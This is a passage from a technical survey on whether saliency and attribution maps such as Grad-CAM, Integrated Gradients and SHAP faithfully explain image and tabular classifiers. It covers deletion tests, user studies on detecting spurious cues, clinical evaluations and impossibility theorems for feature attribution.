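Checking a map against a known answer and testing it by removing inputs can give exactly the same result. Matuszek and colleagues prove that, on their networks with capped outputs, a perfect ranking always has a cut-off that separates the motif atoms from the rest. Removing the atoms above the cut-off destroys the prediction, and keeping only those atoms preserves it. The two checks agree less well when a map marks only part of the answer. If a molecule contains the motif twice, a map that marks one copy preserves the prediction with fewer atoms, so it scores better on a test that rewards small explanations. But removing that copy doesn't change the prediction, because the other copy remains.

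Removal tests can also rank methods differently from randomisation tests. For example, Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation did better than Integrated Gradients under occlusion. No single ranking could fit both kinds of test, because randomisation tests measure how much an explanation depends on the model's weights, while removal tests measure how much the highlighted inputs affect the output.

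Even the same test can rank methods differently on different data. Jia and colleagues repeated their deletion test on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products, using 200 images of defective items and networks pretrained on ImageNet. They also measured how well each map overlapped with the outline of the defect:

| Network | Map | Deletion area | RISE's deletion area | Overlap of map with defect |
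|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 |
| Swin | Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet-121 | Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 |
| Vision transformer | Attention Rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 |

On the wafers, RISE was far ahead and Grad-CAM was at chance level. Here, Grad-CAM beat RISE on all three networks where the researchers used Grad-CAM, and RISE still did poorly with finer masks. Attention Rollout had the best deletion area of the architecture-specific maps on the wafers but the worst here. Yet it overlapped most with the defects, so anyone judging the maps by location would have chosen the one that did worst in the deletion test.

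Many things changed between the two experiments, including the size of the images, the pretraining and the number of classes, so the results cannot show which of them reversed the order. The molecular networks allow a cleaner comparison. Matuszek and colleagues tested each network with two final steps that lead to the same decisions, one that takes the maximum over all atoms and one that caps the output at 1. They measured how often a motif atom ranks above another atom, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

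| Method | Maximum | Capped output |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |

With the maximum, the simplest method does as well as Integrated Gradients, and all three methods lose points mainly because the maximum passes gradients back to only one copy of a repeated motif. With the capped output, the scores of the two simpler methods drop sharply. A benchmark that used only the maximum would not have shown that Integrated Gradients is worth the extra computation.

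Matuszek and colleagues therefore warn against using their networks to rank attribution methods. Hand-built networks can prove that a particular failure is possible and show how it happens, but not how often it happens in trained networks. To learn that, a user has to test the map on the network and data in question, removing inputs in a way that makes sense for that data and comparing the result with removal in random order.

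## Do the maps help people find out what a model relies on?

People often use maps to find out whether a model relies on something it should ignore. Selvaraju and colleagues describe an early success with Grad-CAM. They trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 images of each from a popular search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine but was only 82% accurate on the test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network had misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

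They then added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, keeping the number of images per class the same. The retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set, and example maps highlighted a white coat and a stethoscope. The pattern of mistakes and the effect of rebalancing both support the diagnosis, whether or not Grad-CAM is faithful.

Sundararajan and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to find a different kind of fault in a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Several atoms of the same molecule received identical attributions, even though they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers examined the architecture and found that it didn't fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so any two atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each type contributed identically.

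In both cases, an expert noticed something odd in the maps and then confirmed it by other means. But these are single cases that researchers chose to report, so they can't show how often maps miss a fault or suggest one that isn't there.

### What crowd workers could tell from the maps

Selvaraju and colleagues also ran two studies with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one, 43 workers saw maps of photographs that contained objects from exactly two categories, and said which of the two each map showed. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation. Random guessing would be right half the time, so Guided Grad-CAM was about 11 percentage points better than chance.

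In the other study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 with maps from AlexNet, a less accurate network. They saw only images that both networks had classified correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to 2 (clearly VGG-16). The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation, so workers could identify the more accurate network even though both made the same predictions.

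However, Guided Backpropagation alone produced most of this effect, and its maps hardly change when the upper layers of VGG-16 have random weights. The workers may therefore have responded partly to how each architecture affects the look of the maps rather than to what each network had learned. Comparing trained and untrained versions of both networks would have helped to settle this.

Both studies tested Guided Grad-CAM, not the plain heatmaps that most people now call Grad-CAM. Neither study required participants to work out what a network relied on. A worker can recognise a cat in a map, or prefer the network with the clearer picture, without learning whether the network used the cat's fur or the sofa behind it.

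### Faults planted on purpose

A better test is to give a network a known fault and see whether people find it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) with a network that separates birds from dogs. They placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell the skies from the bamboo forests with 97% accuracy when no animal was present, so it had learned the backgrounds.

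The maps reflected this. The researchers used SSIM to compare each map with an ideal one that highlights only the background. Integrated Gradients scored 0.70, the highest of fifteen methods. The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the maps of the mislabelled images looked much like those from a network trained with the correct labels. The SSIM between the two sets of maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method.

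Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The table shows the median ratings:

| Model | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
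|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With Integrated Gradients, the median was the same for the normal model and the one that relied on the background. The input gradient and SmoothGrad did better, although some participants still recommended the faulty model. Most participants said that the faulty model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but many did not treat this as a reason to reject the model.

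The participants rejected the model trained with wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. This may be specific to dogs, which most people can recognise. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might pay more attention to the maps in a task where they have no expertise. But they would also find it harder to judge whether a highlighted region made sense. The study did not include Grad-CAM.

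### Cues that nobody has mentioned

A background of sky or bamboo is easy to notice. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined a harder case, in which the user does not know about the cue the model relies on. They used hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. In each dataset, they added a cue to the training images of one class: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

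To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with it. They counted a network as normal if, for every cue and class, fewer than 10% switched.

For the tag, they compared the Integrated Gradients maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag:

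| SSIM with a map of the tag alone | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal network | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

The first row suggests that Integrated Gradients can reveal a visible cue, but the values in the second row are nearly as high, especially for dog breeds, even though the normal network ignores the tag. Someone who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't conclude that the network relies on it. Guided Backpropagation marked the tag most clearly when the network relied on it, but also produced more false alarms than the other methods.

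A user who does not know about the tag may also never look at an image that contains it, and no map can highlight a tag that is absent. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the maps that the two networks produced for images without the tag, and concluded that the maps would not alert a user to the fault. For Integrated Gradients, this comparison is hard to interpret. The SSIM was between 0.35 and 0.39, which they classify as weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But the maps of two separately trained networks can differ for many reasons, and a user normally has only one network.

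None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. Some real cues may be just as hard to see. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which may not show up in any one part of the image.

They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Some participants knew about the possible cues and others did not. They rated models with the help of SmoothGrad, with one of two methods that do not produce heatmaps, or with predictions alone:

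| Median rating of the faulty model | Not told about the cues | Told about the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (measures reliance on concepts that the user defines) | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions (rank the training images that affected a prediction most) | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more cautious, and they gave lower ratings than with predictions alone. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and only participants who knew about the cues and used TCAV tended to reject the faulty model. The study didn't include Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM, so its evidence about them is indirect.

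*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a score for this ability that applies to every type of explanation. However, a score computed from the maps does not measure whether a person would notice the necessary information, even if the maps contain it.

### Clinical studies

Medical studies often test whether a map marks the abnormality that a radiologist would mark. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun and colleagues, 2020) evaluated eight methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one for collapsed lungs and one for pneumonia. It tested whether the maps located the abnormality, whether they changed when the network's weights were randomised, and whether they agreed across separately trained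 networks, with the same architecture and with different ones. Every method failed at least one of these tests.

In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven methods with radiologists on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally located abnormalities better than the other methods but significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap was largest for small or complex-shaped abnormalities. This is a good reason not to use Grad-CAM to outline a disease, but poor localisation alone does not make a map unfaithful to the model.

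Agreement with doctors does not make a map faithful either. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from a chest X-ray classifier and rated their plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. They judged that 95% of the maps matched the expected region completely or partly, and that 9% showed attention to visible artefacts. But all 100 maps came from X-rays that the network had classified correctly, so the review left out the mistakes, where misplaced attention might matter most. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in an example of a malignant tumour, even though their results in the deletion tests differed.

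Other studies have measured whether maps improve the doctors' own decisions. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. However, the radiologists had already seen the images once when they read them with the maps.

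To measure what a map adds, a study has to compare it with showing the network's prediction alone. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which adding saliency maps did not improve clinicians' performance over the prediction alone. In 2019, Rory Sayres and colleagues made a similar comparison for Integrated Gradients. Ophthalmologists graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy unaided, with the network's predicted grades, or with both the grades and the maps. Compared with unaided grading, the grades and maps together improved accuracy for patients with the disease but reduced it for patients without it. One possible explanation for the drop is that a map always highlights something, and a doctor may mistake a highlighted spot on a healthy retina for a lesion.

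### Same attributions, opposite behaviour

Poor displays or a lack of training might explain some of these difficulties, but there is also a mathematical limit on what anyone can infer from Integrated Gradients. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who wants to know how the score would respond if a feature changed somewhat. For example, a loan applicant may ask whether to raise or lower a number on the application, or a doctor may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

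Suppose that a feature x has the value 2, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know what happens between 1.5 and 2.5. Here are four possible models:

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 2 | Score at 2.5 | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| B: 3x − 4ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| C: 1 + ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| D: −x + 2ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

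Models A and B give x the same attribution, because completeness requires it to equal the change in score from the baseline to the input. But raising x increases A's score and decreases B's. B's score rises steeply to 3 at x = 1 and then falls, and the attribution shows only the net change. Both models also have the same scores at the baseline and at the input, so checking those scores wouldn't help the user tell the models apart.

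Models A and C, by contrast, are identical for every x above 1, including the whole range that interests the user, but x has an attribution of 2 in A and 1 in C because the models differ at the baseline. In model D, the attribution is zero even though the score depends on x throughout that range. Adding the same function of other features to each model would not change any of these attributions.

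Bilodeau and colleagues found that researchers had used Shapley values to study which rules for admitting patients to clinical trials affected the estimated benefit of a treatment. The researchers took values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect. Model D shows the risk in this, since a value of zero can also result from effects that cancel.

### The theorem and its conditions

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same construction works for any local behaviour and any attribution, as long as the attribution method satisfies completeness and a form of linearity. This linearity means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

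The theorem also needs two conditions:

- The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes that the user cares about. This is usually true of a black image or a row of zeros.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with different straight-line pieces outside that range. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

Under these conditions, no rule that uses only the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing. In the example, suppose a user who sees an attribution of 2 concludes "rising" with probability 0.8. The user is then right with probability 0.8 for model A and 0.2 for model B. Whatever probability the user chooses, these two add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the attribution and flipped a coin. More computing power or a better display would not help, because the two models have the same attributions.

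This result may not apply if the user knows more about the model. For example, if the score is linear in the features, model B is impossible, and the attribution divided by the distance from the baseline gives the correct slope. The input gradient also gives the correct answer when the changes are small enough, because it does not depend on the score at a distant baseline. Over a wider range it can also fail, for example when the score is flat at the input but rises a short distance away.

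The theorem is consistent with the axioms behind Integrated Gradients, since the attribution of 2 is still the correct change in score from the baseline. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, which lacks completeness, but Grad-CAM has no guarantee for this task either.

### How often does this happen?

Bilodeau and colleagues examine whether a guarantee that fails for some models could still hold for most. They consider a simple family of models that includes ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and set the input to 1. They conclude that if the average of the squared baseline values is between ½ and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for 25% to 50% of these models.

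The result needs a further condition, such as baselines that average to zero. If the baselines are −0.8 and 0.8 with equal probability, the signs disagree for about 31% of the models. With 0.8 as the only baseline, which also satisfies the result's stated condition, they disagree for about 2%. With 0 as the only baseline, they disagree for 15%. The attribution is therefore a better guide to the slope when the baseline is close to the input, but how much better depends on the model.

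Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets, such as credit applications, and three datasets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and picked 20 test examples. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the network's output. They then tried to predict from the attributions whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

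Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. For Integrated Gradients, using each feature's minimum value as the baseline generally worked better than using zeros, but both were often near chance. On some of the tables, the input gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) did much better. On the images, no method clearly beat random guessing.

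The results for tables are more worrying than those for images, because a row in a table often describes a person who wants to know what to change. The image test treated each pixel as a separate feature, but people usually want to know about a tag, a face or a background rather than the effect of making one pixel slightly brighter. Adding up attributions over a region might work better or worse than using them pixel by pixel, but the theorem also extends to groups of features, so its worst case still applies to regions.

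*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result. It shows that giving each feature its own score cannot represent even very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It therefore proposes scoring groups of features together. It also criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering only negative results, which is not quite fair, since they also prove that a simpler approach works.

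### Testing the model directly

The simpler approach is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose someone wants to know whether moving a feature by up to 0.05 in one direction affects the score, and the slope of the score never exceeds 1. If the score changes by 0.01 anywhere in that range, the slope limit means it must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of the range. A value chosen at random from the range therefore has at least a 20% chance of revealing the effect, and eleven such values have at least a 91% chance. If the feature has no effect, the test never wrongly reports one.

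The number of evaluations needed rises quickly when many features can vary independently. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 are enough to find, with over 90% probability, a similar effect among ten pixels of a watermark. The guarantee also requires a known limit on the slope, which users of real networks may not have.

A user who suspects that a model relies on a watermark can add the whole watermark to images without one, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their tag, and count how often the prediction changes. This avoids having to try every combination of the watermark's pixels. Similarly, the developers of the doctor–nurse classifier could have compared its error rates for men and women. Such tests measure the model's behaviour directly, although any altered images still have to look like ones the model might encounter.

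Direct tests can only check for cues that somebody has already thought of, such as the watermark or gender. A map can suggest what to test. The highlighted faces gave Selvaraju and colleagues a reason to look at gender, and the identical attributions gave Sundararajan and colleagues a reason to examine the architecture. The impossibility theorem does not rule out this use, since it concerns conclusions drawn from the attributions alone. When a map is used this way, a false lead results in an unnecessary test. A missed cue is more serious, because a user who sees an ordinary-looking map may decide that no test is needed.
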